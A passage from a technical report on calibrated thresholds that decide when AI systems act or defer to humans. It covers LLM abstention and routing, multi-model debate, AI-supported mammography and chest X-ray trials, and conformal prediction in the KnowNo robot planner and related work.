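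With a cruder agreement score, which counts matching pairs of answers, the model abstained on every TriviaQA question at the 10% limit once there were 300 or more calibration cases. At a 20% limit it abstained on only 14% and was wrong on 13%. Even full agreement among the answers was apparently not enough to get under 10%. The model must have repeated the same wrong answer every time on a sizeable share of questions, which no agreement threshold can detect.

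The labels are imperfect too, because a program decides whether an answer matches the correct one. For Temporal Sequences, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 pairs by hand and concluded that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one, a possible gap as large as the 5% limit.

### Choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one

A system can defer to another model instead of a person. In *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin and Bauer (2026) send some questions to a cheap language model, Mixtral-8x7B, and the rest to GPT-4, which cost 24.5 times as much per question. A simple statistical model estimates from the question whether the cheap model will answer it well enough. An error here means that the cheap model is wrong where GPT-4 would have been right. Questions that both models would get wrong don't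 count as errors, so the limit does not cover the total error rate.

Uddin and Bauer put a Clopper–Pearson limit on the error rate among the routed questions, with δ at 10%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they allowed an error rate of 30%. The system routed 37% of questions to the cheap model and had an error rate of 28.0%. A threshold that only looked acceptable on past data routed 60% and had an error rate of 31.7%, above the allowed 30%. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, they allowed 20%. The calibrated system routed 90% of questions, with an error rate of 19.1% and a cost saving of 87%.

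The two limits are generous, since the cheap model would have got only about 22% of MMLU questions wrong if it had answered all of them. The guarantee is also weaker than the title suggests. The method takes the lowest threshold whose upper limit passes, without dividing δ among the candidates, which is safe only if the error rate falls steadily as the threshold rises. In Uddin and Bauer's data, this held for 99.3% of steps on GSM8K and 99.8% on MMLU. They tested a single split of the data.

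They also worked out that routing is possible only if the share of safe questions routed, divided by the share of unsafe questions routed, is at least (1 − π)(1 − α)/(πα), where π is the share of questions that are safe to route. For GSM8K, with π at 64.6% and α at 30%, the minimum ratio is 1.28. For a weaker model, code-llama-34b, on MMLU, it is 10.9, which is practically out of reach for a simple router.

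Overall, the GSM8K router was barely better than chance, with a 0.578 probability of scoring a random safe question above a random unsafe one. A probability of 0.608 would have ensured success under a mild assumption about the curve's shape. The router still worked because it separated safe from unsafe questions well enough among its most confident choices.

### Models that debate before they act

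Two papers at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, apply thresholds to a group of models. In both, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answer a multiple-choice question, read each other's reasoning and answer again, for four rounds in all. Each model states a probability for every option, and the system averages the three models' probabilities.

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses the danger that the models may agree on a wrong answer. On 4,158 test questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, all three models gave the same wrong answer 586 times in the last round. The system keeps every option whose average probability reaches a calibrated cut-off, and it acts only if exactly one option remains. With a 95% target, it kept more than one option in 81.9% of the 586 cases, and so would have asked a person. It would also have asked a person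 in 31.9% of the cases where all three models agreed on the right answer.

The guarantee covers only the probability that the options kept at a round fixed in advance include the right answer. It doesn't limit the error rate when a single option remains, and it doesn't apply if the system stops at the first round with one option left. The 81.9% also describes only the last round, and a system that stops early might already have acted on some of those wrong answers.

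The results varied widely by subject. In law, the last-round cut-off was so low that an option needed an average probability of only 0.3% to stay under consideration. The early-stopping system acted on 6% of law questions. In mathematics, the models were right so often that the 95% target required almost no deferral. The system acted on 98% of questions, and the last-round check flagged only 4 of the 35 unanimous wrong answers. A simple rule that acts when the top probability is at least 95% did about as well overall, stopping 79.4% of the unanimous errors and 26.8% of the unanimous correct answers.

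Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, limit the acted-and-wrong rate with a guarantee that allows the system to stop at any round. They summarize each debate with two numbers, the top average probability and its lead over the runner-up. The system then finds up to 512 calibration debates with similar values and calculates the fraction that ended with the right answer. It subtracts one allowance for sampling error and another for the differences between those debates and the current one. It acts if the result is at least 1 − α.

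The user's total budget, β, is the sum of δ, α and a third term for the information lost by reducing a debate to two numbers. The guarantee assumes that the allowance for differences is large enough and that the lost information is within its term. Calibration data can't confirm either assumption, and the probability that either one fails adds to the error limit.

Wang, Xie and colleagues report that the system acted on up to 84% of questions, was right on up to 96% of those, and used only 9–12% of its error budget on the datasets where it acted. But they had chosen each budget on training data so that errors would use at most a tenth of it. With their settings, the system also can never act on a budget below about 12.6%. The allowance for sampling error is at least 7.6 percentage points, so even if all 512 similar debates had ended correctly, the system could guarantee only 92.4% accuracy,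 and they reserve another 5 points for the other two terms. Debates on the ARC-Challenge science questions end with a wrong answer only about 5% of the time, so a system that acted on every question would meet any budget large enough for this one to act.

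## Breast screening: an AI score that decides how many radiologists read a scan

Researchers tested most of the thresholds above on archived questions or images with known answers. A Swedish team put a breast-screening threshold into routine use, then followed the screened women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed.

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. But many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used an AI system's risk score to decide which mammograms got a second reader. The AI never cleared a woman on its own. If an AI error meant that she didn't get a second reader, one radiologist still read her mammogram.

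### The MASAI threshold

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial in which a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported reading or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, on a scale meant to put about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. When the program returned no score, which happened for 0.7% of the women, the mammogram went to standard double reading.

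The program also marked suspicious spots on mammograms scoring 8 or more. It flagged the riskiest 1%, those scoring above 9.8, and the radiologists had instructions to call the women back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Both cut-offs are percentiles of the score, and neither comes from a risk budget. The case for putting the first one at 10 was that, in earlier studies on past mammograms, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had that score. As a safeguard, the team could stop the trial if, after 80,000 women, the AI group's detection rate was as low as 3 cancers per 1,000. The rate was 6.1. Lång and colleagues also counted the cancers at each score:

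| Score | Radiologists | Mammograms | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | one | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | one | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The top score thus covered 7% of the mammograms and 85% of the cancers found. Choosing the cut-off by Chow's method would also require knowing how many cancers a second reader would have found just below it. The trial couldn't measure this, because only one radiologist read those mammograms.

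### Cancers found and cancers missed

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found by screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers.

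| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The team had decided in advance to accept the AI-supported procedure if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than standard reading. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the procedure passed. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reported a 12% reduction, but the interval is too wide to show that there was one. At the standard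 group's rate, an 18% increase would mean about one extra interval cancer per 3,000 women.

The gain in sensitivity is less clear than it looks, because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers (the rates imply about 82, against 93 in the other group). Even with 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 78%. Random assignment should have made the true number of cancers similar in both groups. Apart from chance, the surplus must therefore be cancers that standard reading would have found at a later round or that would never have caused harm.

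The errors may also be spread unevenly across cancer types. Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers of most types but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40 in the control group), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Hernström and colleagues considered whether these cancers tend to get low scores, but an earlier study didn't support this, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

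The trial tested the cut-off together with the marks, the visible scores and the instruction about the riskiest 1%, so we can't tell how much of the result is due to the cut-off alone. The way the AI is used probably matters. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, discusses MASAI alongside a Swedish study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and detection rose by 4%. The review advises against using a pooled average of such trials because they addressed different questions.

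### Two thresholds and sites they were not tuned on

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues studied an arrangement in which the AI makes some decisions itself. It gives each mammogram a score between 0 and 1. It classifies mammograms that score below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and it refers the rest to a radiologist. Vara, the German company that develops the software, funded the study and employed several of its researchers.

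They used 1.2 million past examinations from eight German sites. They trained the AI on part of the data from six of the sites and set the thresholds on another part. In their main setting, 97% of cancers scored above the lower threshold and 98% of normal mammograms scored below the upper one.

Limiting the error rate among cancers alone, rather than among all cases, prevents a program from meeting the limit by calling every mammogram normal. Screening finds cancer in about 6 women in 1,000, so such a program would be wrong in only 0.6% of cases and could meet a 1% limit on either selective risk or the acted-and-wrong rate.

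The researchers then tried sixteen pairs of thresholds on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from the two sites not used for training or tuning. Each cell of the table gives sensitivity and then specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared). The radiologists, each reading alone, had 87.2% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity.

| Cancers kept above the lower threshold | Correctly classified as normal by the AI | Upper threshold at 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% |
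|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73.8% | 86.8 / 95.9 | 88.3 / 95.2 | 89.0 / 94.5 | 90.6 / 92.9 |
| 97% | 63.0% | 88.4 / 95.0 | 89.8 / 94.3 | 90.6 / 93.7 | 92.1 / 92.1 |
| 98% | 53.1% | 89.3 / 94.4 | 90.7 / 93.7 | 91.5 / 93.0 | 93.0 / 91.4 |
| 99% | 44.5% | 89.6 / 94.0 | 91.0 / 93.3 | 91.8 / 92.6 | 93.3 / 91.0 |

The results carried over well to the new sites. In all sixteen settings, sensitivity there was within 0.6 percentage points of its value on unseen examinations from the six familiar sites, and specificity was 0.2 to 1.2 points higher. But the advantage over radiologists shrank, from 4.0 points of sensitivity to 2.6 in the main setting, mostly because the radiologists at the new sites were better.

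Without referral, the AI did worse than the radiologists. Leibig and colleagues gave this version a single threshold, chosen to match the radiologists' sensitivity on the tuning data. At the new sites, its sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points lower than theirs and its specificity was 2.0 points lower.

These results come from a simulation, which generously assumes that radiologists accept every confident classification and that the only cancers are those found by either of the original two readers. The data contain no interval cancers, so they can't show whether the AI would have caught cancers that both readers missed.

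*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) followed a later version of the system in routine use at 12 German sites. In this study the classifications were only advice. A "normal" tag appeared in the radiologist's worklist, and an alert appeared if the radiologist cleared a mammogram that the AI found highly suspicious. The thresholds came from past data and were expected to tag about 60% of mammograms as normal and trigger the alert for 1.5%. The actual shares were 56.7% and 1.5%.

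Among 461,818 women, the statistically adjusted breast cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without. Radiologists called back slightly fewer women when they had AI support. The study was not randomised, since the radiologists chose when to use the AI.

### A certified limit without outcomes

None of these mammography thresholds has a distribution-free certificate. *CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides one for chest X-rays, but without evidence from patients. For each of 14 findings, such as a mass or a collapsed lung, the system separately decides whether to accept the AI's yes-or-no answer or escalate it to a stronger model or a person. It limits the acted-and-wrong rate, which measures how often it accepts a wrong answer, to 5% for each finding.

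Each X-ray goes through five image classifiers. A small neural network then estimates the chance of error from their average output, three measures of their uncertainty or disagreement, and one measure of how unusual the image looks. Conformal risk control, which limits an average loss, sets the threshold on that estimate for each finding. The data were 112,120 archived X-rays, half for training the classifiers, an eighth for the error estimate, an eighth for the thresholds and a quarter for testing.

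Without a threshold, the classifiers were wrong on 9.2% of answers, averaged over the findings. With thresholds, the system accepted 91.3% of answers and had an average acted-and-wrong rate of 3.9%. Thirteen findings met the 5% limit, and only pneumothorax (collapsed lung) exceeded it, at 5.9%.

A marginal guarantee allows some thresholds to produce rates above the 5% limit, but the rates varied more than expected. With about 14,000 images for setting each threshold, they should fall within roughly half a percentage point of 5% where the limit determines the threshold, but they ranged from 3.5% to 5.9%. Repeated images of the same patients may explain part of this variation, since they carry less information than independent images. The calibration and test patients may also have differed.

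The classifiers alone met the limit for four of the thirteen findings because they were wrong on fewer than 5% of images, so the system accepted nearly all their answers. For hernia, one of the four, the error rate was 1.1%. A classifier that always answered "no" would also satisfy the guarantee for any finding present in fewer than 5% of X-rays. Setting a separate limit for each finding prevents correct answers on a common finding from masking errors on a rare one, but correct answers on the many healthy patients can still mask missed cases of the same finding.

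Li and colleagues also attached the system to MedRAX, an AI agent that interprets chest X-rays with the help of other programs. They recalibrated the thresholds on 2,000 images from CheXpert, a second X-ray collection. The average acted-and-wrong rate fell from 20.9% to 4.6%, while the share of answers accepted rose slightly, from 65.6% to 68.4%. The rate still exceeded 5% for three of 12 findings, including pneumonia, where it rose from 1.4% with MedRAX deciding alone to 6.3%.

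### What a trial and a certificate each cover

Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for any classifier, and a hospital with labelled images could recalibrate the threshold quickly after a software update. But the guarantee assumes that every escalated case is free of error and that the labels are right. Nobody acted on the system's decisions, so there is no evidence of how using it would affect patients.

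MASAI measured the combined result of the software, the threshold and the radiologists, including cancers that every reader had missed and that no archive could have labelled on the day of the scan. The random assignment also shows what would have happened under standard reading. The confidence interval is somewhat like a high-probability guarantee. The team tested a single procedure fixed beforehand, so the interval needs no correction for a search over thresholds.

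But the MASAI result doesn't provide a way to set the next threshold. It applies to one version of Transpara, one maker's mammography machines and 16 radiologists at a single unit, and it came almost five years after the first woman was screened. Vara updated the AI models in the German study three times in 20 months. Anyone who moves the MASAI cut-off or installs new software must either assume the results still hold or measure them again. The certificate also has to be renewed after such changes, but that takes calibration data rather than another two years of follow-up.

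### Effects on the radiologists

The threshold changes the mix of cases each reader sees. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, radiologists found cancer in about one mammogram in 14 on the double-reading list and one in 1,000 on the single-reading list, compared with one in 200 under standard reading. They called back 14% of the women on the double-reading list, and half of those called back had cancer. On the single-reading list they called back 1.2%, and 8% of those had cancer. Lång and colleagues showed readers the scores, expecting them to be more alert to high-risk mammograms and less prone to false alarms on the others. The trial had no group in which radiologists read the same sorted lists with the scores hidden, so it can't separate the effect of seeing the scores from the difference in cases.

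The radiologists did not always follow the score. Despite the instruction about the riskiest 1%, they called back only 39% of those women. Radiologists in Germany accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts that appeared after they had cleared a mammogram, and the accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues won't know how many cancers were among the rejected alerts until they have follow-up data.

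The German radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The researchers could not time readings without AI support, so some of the difference may be because the tagged mammograms are easier to read.

Eisemann and colleagues' counts give a weak sign of over-reliance on the AI. Among mammograms the AI classified as normal, screening found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations (0.13 per 1,000) in the AI-supported group and 25 in 107,164 (0.23 per 1,000) in the other group. Yet radiologists sent almost the same share of these mammograms to a joint review, 5.2% and 5.1%. The comparison rests on 45 cancers, and the radiologists chose which mammograms to read with the AI.

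That choice depended on the threshold. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the mammograms it had tagged normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult cases. The AI-supported group therefore had a larger share of mammograms tagged normal than the comparison group, 59.4% against 53.3%, and the researchers had to replace their planned analysis.

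The way radiologists read scans may also change over time. In MASAI, the AI group's cancer detection rate was 20% higher than the control group's after 80,000 women and 29% higher at the end of the trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and come to trust it more, though chance could also explain the increase. If radiologists do adapt, the error rate at a fixed threshold can change even when the software and the women screened stay the same.

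## A robot that asks which object is meant: conformal prediction sets

Unlike a system that defers a mammogram to a radiologist, a robot that stops over an unclear instruction has to work out what to ask. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter holds a metal bowl and a plastic one, a useful question names the bowls the person might mean. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that narrows the possible actions to a small set. The robot acts if the set contains one action and otherwise asks the person to choose. A statistical guarantee limits how often the right action is missing from the set.

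### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

KnowNo turns each instruction into a multiple-choice question for a language model. The model receives the instruction, a list of the objects in view and a few worked examples, and writes four possible actions. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order. It then asks the model for the letter of the right option and records the probability the model gives to each letter.

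Scoring a single letter avoids a bias against long sentences. A sentence's probability is the product of its parts' probabilities, so it shrinks as the sentence grows. In the simulated test whose options varied most in length, the robot asked for clarification on 79% of instructions with letter scores and on all of them with sentence scores.

Like the debate system described earlier, the program keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off and acts if exactly one remains. If several remain, the person picks the right one, or describes the action if the right answer is "not listed". If the right option isn't among those kept, the person stops the robot and the task counts as a failure. In effect, the cut-off is a deference threshold on the second-best option. When the best option reaches it, the robot asks for help if the second-best does too.

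### The quantile and its proof

KnowNo sets the cut-off by conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others introduced in 2005. People first label N example scenarios with the right option. Each scenario i gets a nonconformity score

s_i = 1 − p_i,

where p_i is the probability the model gave to the right option. The score is high when the model thought the right option unlikely. For a budget α, the program sorts the scores and takes

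q̂ = the k-th smallest of s_1, …, s_N, with k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. It then keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.

The proof needs only exchangeability. Let s be the score of the right option in a new scenario. That option is in the set exactly when s is at most q̂, the k-th smallest of the N calibration scores. If no scores tie, s is equally likely to be in any of the N + 1 places when all the scores are sorted together. It is at most q̂ exactly when it is in one of the first k places, which has probability k/(N + 1). This is at least 1 − α by the choice of k. Ties can only raise the probability.

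*Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) derives most of conformal prediction from a few basic facts about exchangeability like this one.

The formula uses N + 1 because the new scenario's score is ranked along with the N calibration scores. With 20 calibration scores and a 15% budget, 85% of 20 is 17, but a new score would be at or below the 17th smallest in only 17 of 21 cases, or 81%. The formula therefore uses the 18th. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) notes that the simpler quantile, which ignores the new case, would need stronger assumptions about the data.

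### A calibration with 19 scores

Suppose people have labelled 19 scenarios, and the model gave the right option these probabilities, from highest to lowest (the numbers are invented):

0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.83, 0.79, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.61, 0.52, 0.45, 0.38, 0.31, 0.17, 0.06.

With a 15% budget, k is 20 × 0.85 = 17. The 17th smallest nonconformity score is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69, so the program keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.31. Three new instructions then turn out as follows:

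| Instruction | Best option | Second-best option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me the Coke" | Coke, 0.93 | Pepsi, 0.04 | acts |
| "Place the bowl in the microwave" | plastic bowl, 0.48 | metal bowl, 0.35 | asks |
| "Put the Coke in the drawer" | top drawer, 0.68 | middle drawer, 0.24 | acts |

When the prediction set contains only the top drawer, the robot puts the Coke there without asking, even if the person meant the middle one. Ren and colleagues report a trial with such a set, which counted as a success because the person happened to want the top drawer. They attribute the single-option set to the model's bias towards top drawers. The guarantee could hold on average even if the robot got the drawer wrong for everyone who meant the middle one.

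With a 5% budget, k is 19 and the cut-off falls to 0.06, so the robot would ask about the drawer. With a 4% budget, k would be 20, but there are only 19 scores, so the program has to keep every option and ask every time. Angelopoulos and Bates treat this as the trivial case, which arises whenever α is below 1/(N + 1).

### One calibration set for many tasks

The proof gives a marginal guarantee, but a robot's owner will usually calibrate once and use the same cut-off for months, so KnowNo uses the high-probability version. Across calibration sets, coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and N + 1 − k, and KnowNo raises k until the probability that coverage falls below 1 − α is at most δ.

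Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and δ = 0.01. For a 15% budget, the marginal formula takes the 341st smallest score. The high-probability version uses the beta formula and takes the 357th, which gives an average set coverage of about 89%. The extra four percentage points give 99% confidence that coverage with this particular calibration set is at least 85%.

No cut-off would meet this condition with the 19 scores above. Even if the program kept every option that scored at least 0.06, there would be a 4.6% chance that the true set coverage was below 85%. It takes at least 29 examples to bring that chance under 1%. Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks.

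### Tasks with several steps

Many tasks need a series of decisions. If a task had three independent steps, and the prediction set at each step had a 75% chance of containing the right option, all three sets would contain it in only about 42% of tasks. The steps also aren't exchangeable, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks. For each calibration task, people label the right action at every step, and the program records the probability the model gave each of those actions. The task's score is the lowest of these probabilities, so a task with probabilities of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.70 scores 0.40. The program then calculates the quantile as before, counting each task as one case.

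During a new task, the robot can't see later steps, so it applies the same cut-off to each step as it comes. This gives the same result as checking the whole task at once, because the lowest probability reaches the cut-off exactly when all of them do. With probability at least 1 − α, the right action is therefore in the set at every step.

A wrong action could take the robot into situations unlike any in the calibration tasks, where every action was correct. The guarantee still holds because it has already counted the task as a failure. Until the first mistake, the robot sees the situations that a correct run would produce. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) instead runs whole tasks at each candidate threshold, because changing the threshold changes the later steps. The robot arm example later in this report covers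 that approach.

Sometimes several actions are acceptable, as when the robot may pick up three toys in any order. The calibration then follows, at each step, the acceptable action that the model scored highest. The guarantee holds only if a person who answers a question also chooses the acceptable option with the highest score, so the robot lists the options from highest score to lowest.

Longer tasks require a lower cut-off. If steps were independent, a 75% target would mean keeping the right action 91% of the time at each step of a three-step task, and 97% of the time at each step of a ten-step task. The cut-off also applies to easy steps, so the robot may ask more often there too.

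### Results on real robots

Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step version using Google's PaLM 2-L language model and a robot arm that sorted toy food onto two plates, according to whether a person liked it. Each trial had three toys. The instruction listed the person's preferences for only 10 of the 28 toys, so the model had to guess the others or ask. The target success rate was 75%.

They also tested a one-step version with an 85% target on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. Both tests included a robot that always took the model's top choice and one that used an uncalibrated rule. That rule adds options in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a set level, which the researchers chose in simulation to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

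| Task and method | Plan correct | Task completed | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toys, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Sorting toys, uncalibrated rule | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting toys, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% | 67% |
| Kitchen, uncalibrated rule | 87% | 75% | 81% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% | 0% |

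In the sorting task, KnowNo succeeded in 37 of 50 trials, or 74%. That is one percentage point below the target, but 50 trials are far too few to show that the method missed it. Asking questions nearly doubled the success rate, from 38% to 74%, and calibration reduced the number of questions compared with the uncalibrated rule.

### How a robot can meet its target and still ask in nearly every trial

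The guarantee limits how often the robot fails, but not how often it asks for help. A robot that kept all five options at every step, and so always asked, would meet any target. In the sorting task, KnowNo asked at 58% of steps. If the questions had been independent across the three steps of each trial, about 7% of trials (0.42³) would have had no questions. The measured figure was 8%.

Some of these questions were unnecessary. The robot that never asked completed 38% of trials, while KnowNo asked no questions in only 8%. So in roughly 30% of trials or more, KnowNo probably asked even though the model's top choices would have been right. Many of those choices may have been lucky guesses, since there were only two plates.

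Conformal prediction gives the smallest sets on average if the model's probabilities are correct. But a smaller average set doesn't always mean fewer questions. Two sets of two options each lead to two questions, while a set of one and a set of three have the same average size but lead to only one question. Ren and colleagues suggest optimising for single-option sets as future work.

The question rate also depends on how unclear the instructions are. In simulations with an 85% target, KnowNo asked a question for 18% of instructions that used unusual names for objects and 69% of those that gave a vague position. If someone says "next to the green bowl" and means one of its four sides, no model can work out which from the instruction alone.

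A weaker model also leads to more questions. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, KnowNo's plans for the kitchen were still correct 87% of the time, but it asked about 86% of instructions, compared with 67% with PaLM 2-L.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The guarantee holds only if the person answers correctly. The researchers simulated the person's preferences in the sorting task and assumed throughout that people answer correctly. The robot asked 1.74 questions per trial on average, so if a person got 5% of answers wrong, the failure rate could rise by up to 8.7 percentage points. The guarantee for the sorting task would then drop from 75% to about 66%.

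These answers can also prevent accidents. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) tested KnowNo with GPT-4 Turbo on instructions chosen for their safety risks, such as heating food when some of the bowls are unsafe in a microwave. The right option was in the set 83% of the time, but 64% of the sets also contained an unsafe option. A person who picked carelessly from one of those sets could cause an accident.

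The text description of the scene also has to be right. In the sorting task, the object-recognition program often confused dark toys such as the peanut butter and the meat patty. The researchers avoided putting such toys in the same scene, so their success rates don't include these mistakes. A home robot's owner could not keep similar-looking objects apart in this way.

The robot must also be able to carry out the action. In the kitchen, it chose a correct plan 87% of the time, which met the 85% target, but its movements succeeded only about 86% of the time, so it completed 76% of tasks. In the sorting task, the arm failed only once in 50 trials, so the gap between correct plans and completed tasks was much smaller.

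Finally, new scenarios have to come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Ren and colleagues could easily meet this condition because they generated their scenarios from lists and templates. When Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on 100 scenes with new objects and instructions, it succeeded in 80% of them with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4 Turbo, against a target of 85%. A hundred scenes are too few to tell these rates apart reliably. The later section on changing data covers methods for distribution shift.

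A small mismatch seems to appear even without new objects. With 400 examples and δ = 0.01, the average success rate should be about 89%, but Liang and colleagues measured 83% to 84.5% in their four main tests of KnowNo, each with 200 instructions. The test instructions may have been harder than the calibration ones, or the program may not have applied the full safety margin.

### Reasoning before scoring

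Liang and colleagues tried to reduce unnecessary questions by having the model reason about the instruction before it scores the options. They gave the model 400 example tasks in which people had marked the valid options, and it wrote an explanation of why those options were valid. For a new instruction, the program retrieves the three most similar examples and adds their explanations to the prompt to guide the model's reasoning. Conformal prediction determines the cut-off as before.

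They also tested a version without a calibrated cut-off, in which the model names the valid options. The table gives the results for 200 household instructions with GPT-4 Turbo and an 85% target. The third row is the product of the two above it.

| | KnowNo | Reasoning, calibrated | Reasoning, uncalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting rate | 22.5% | 37.0% | 32.5% |
| Selective risk | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
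| Acted-and-wrong rate, approximately | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Right option in the set | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Questions about clear instructions | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Acted unsafely without asking | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

KnowNo came within half a percentage point of its target, but it asked for help on roughly half of the clear instructions. When it acted without asking, it was wrong about a third of the time. The guarantee doesn't limit this error rate, called the selective risk. If all the permitted failures (15% of cases) had been among the 22.5% of cases where the robot acted without asking, its selective risk would have been 67%.

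Reasoning let the calibrated robot act on more instructions with about the same acted-and-wrong rate. Each method took only one to three unsafe actions (last row), too few to compare the methods.

The version without a guarantee did best on almost every measure, probably partly because a cut-off calibrated to an 85% target discards some right options that the model would otherwise have kept. The calibrated method also assumes that only one option is right. If two bowls would both be fine, the model divides its probability between them, which can push either one below the cut-off. Liang and colleagues tried a version that allows several right options, but it produced overly cautious sets.

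### Training the model to need fewer questions

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) takes the cut-off into account when training the model. Ordinary training raises the probability of the right action, and *CoFineLLM* adds a penalty when the set contains both the right action and its strongest rival. This penalty doesn't apply when the right action is missing, so the model first learns to include the right action and then to rule out the alternatives. The method recalculates the cut-off at intervals because the model's probabilities change during training.

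In a test of the method, Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, directed a simulated robot through a grid of coloured objects. The robot could choose from six actions. At a 95% target, the untrained model kept all six in its prediction set and asked at every step. Ordinary training reduced questions to 12.7% of steps, and the added penalty reduced them to 9.7%. The penalty also raised the share of missions completed without any question from 41.2% to 49.8%. Most of the reduction in questions therefore came from making the model better at the task.

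Both trained models completed 98.7% of missions correctly, well above the target. At an 85% target, the model trained with the penalty still reached 97%. Conformal prediction alone should land close to its target, so the excess probably means missions can often succeed by more than one route. The paper describes a single set of 400 calibration missions, which also guides the training. If the final cut-off uses the same missions, the guarantee isn't strict, because the model has already adapted to them.

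The researchers also calibrated on the original 36-cell grid and tested on 80 missions in a 15-cell grid with cars, traffic cones and fire hydrants. Success stayed above 95%, at 98.1% with the penalty and 95.1% without it. This is encouraging, but the missions may have been easier on the smaller grid.

### Teams of robots

The number of possible joint actions grows very quickly with the size of a robot team. Ten robots with ten possible actions each have ten billion combinations, far too many to score. A language model could propose a few combinations, as in KnowNo. However, *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) found that larger teams made it harder for the model to propose valid ones, and that its plans often ended at "not listed".

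Their system, S-ATLAS, has the robots choose in turn, and each robot's prompt includes the choices already made. Each robot has its own prediction set, so a person can see which robot needs help. The success target applies to the team's whole mission. If a robot has more than one option left, the program can first try a different order of turns and ask a person only after a fixed number of failed attempts. The paper reports that S-ATLAS asks fewer questions than a system with a single set for the whole team, and that the difference is larger for bigger teams. In related work, *CommCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to communication between agents.

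Like KnowNo, S-ATLAS assumes that robots carry out every chosen action without error. It also assumes that the objects stay where they are and that the robots know the objects' locations from the start, which is harder to ensure when several robots are moving things around.

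## A phone agent with a harm budget: conformal risk control and Pareto fronts

KnowNo counts every wrong action as one failure, whether the robot fetches the wrong drink or puts a metal bowl in the microwave. People who let an agent use their phone probably care most about a few kinds of failure, such as a payment to the wrong person or an app that gains access to private photos. In *CORA* (2026), Feng, Du and colleagues limit how often such an agent takes a harmful action. They set the threshold with conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from limiting how often the correct answer is left out to limiting other kinds of loss.

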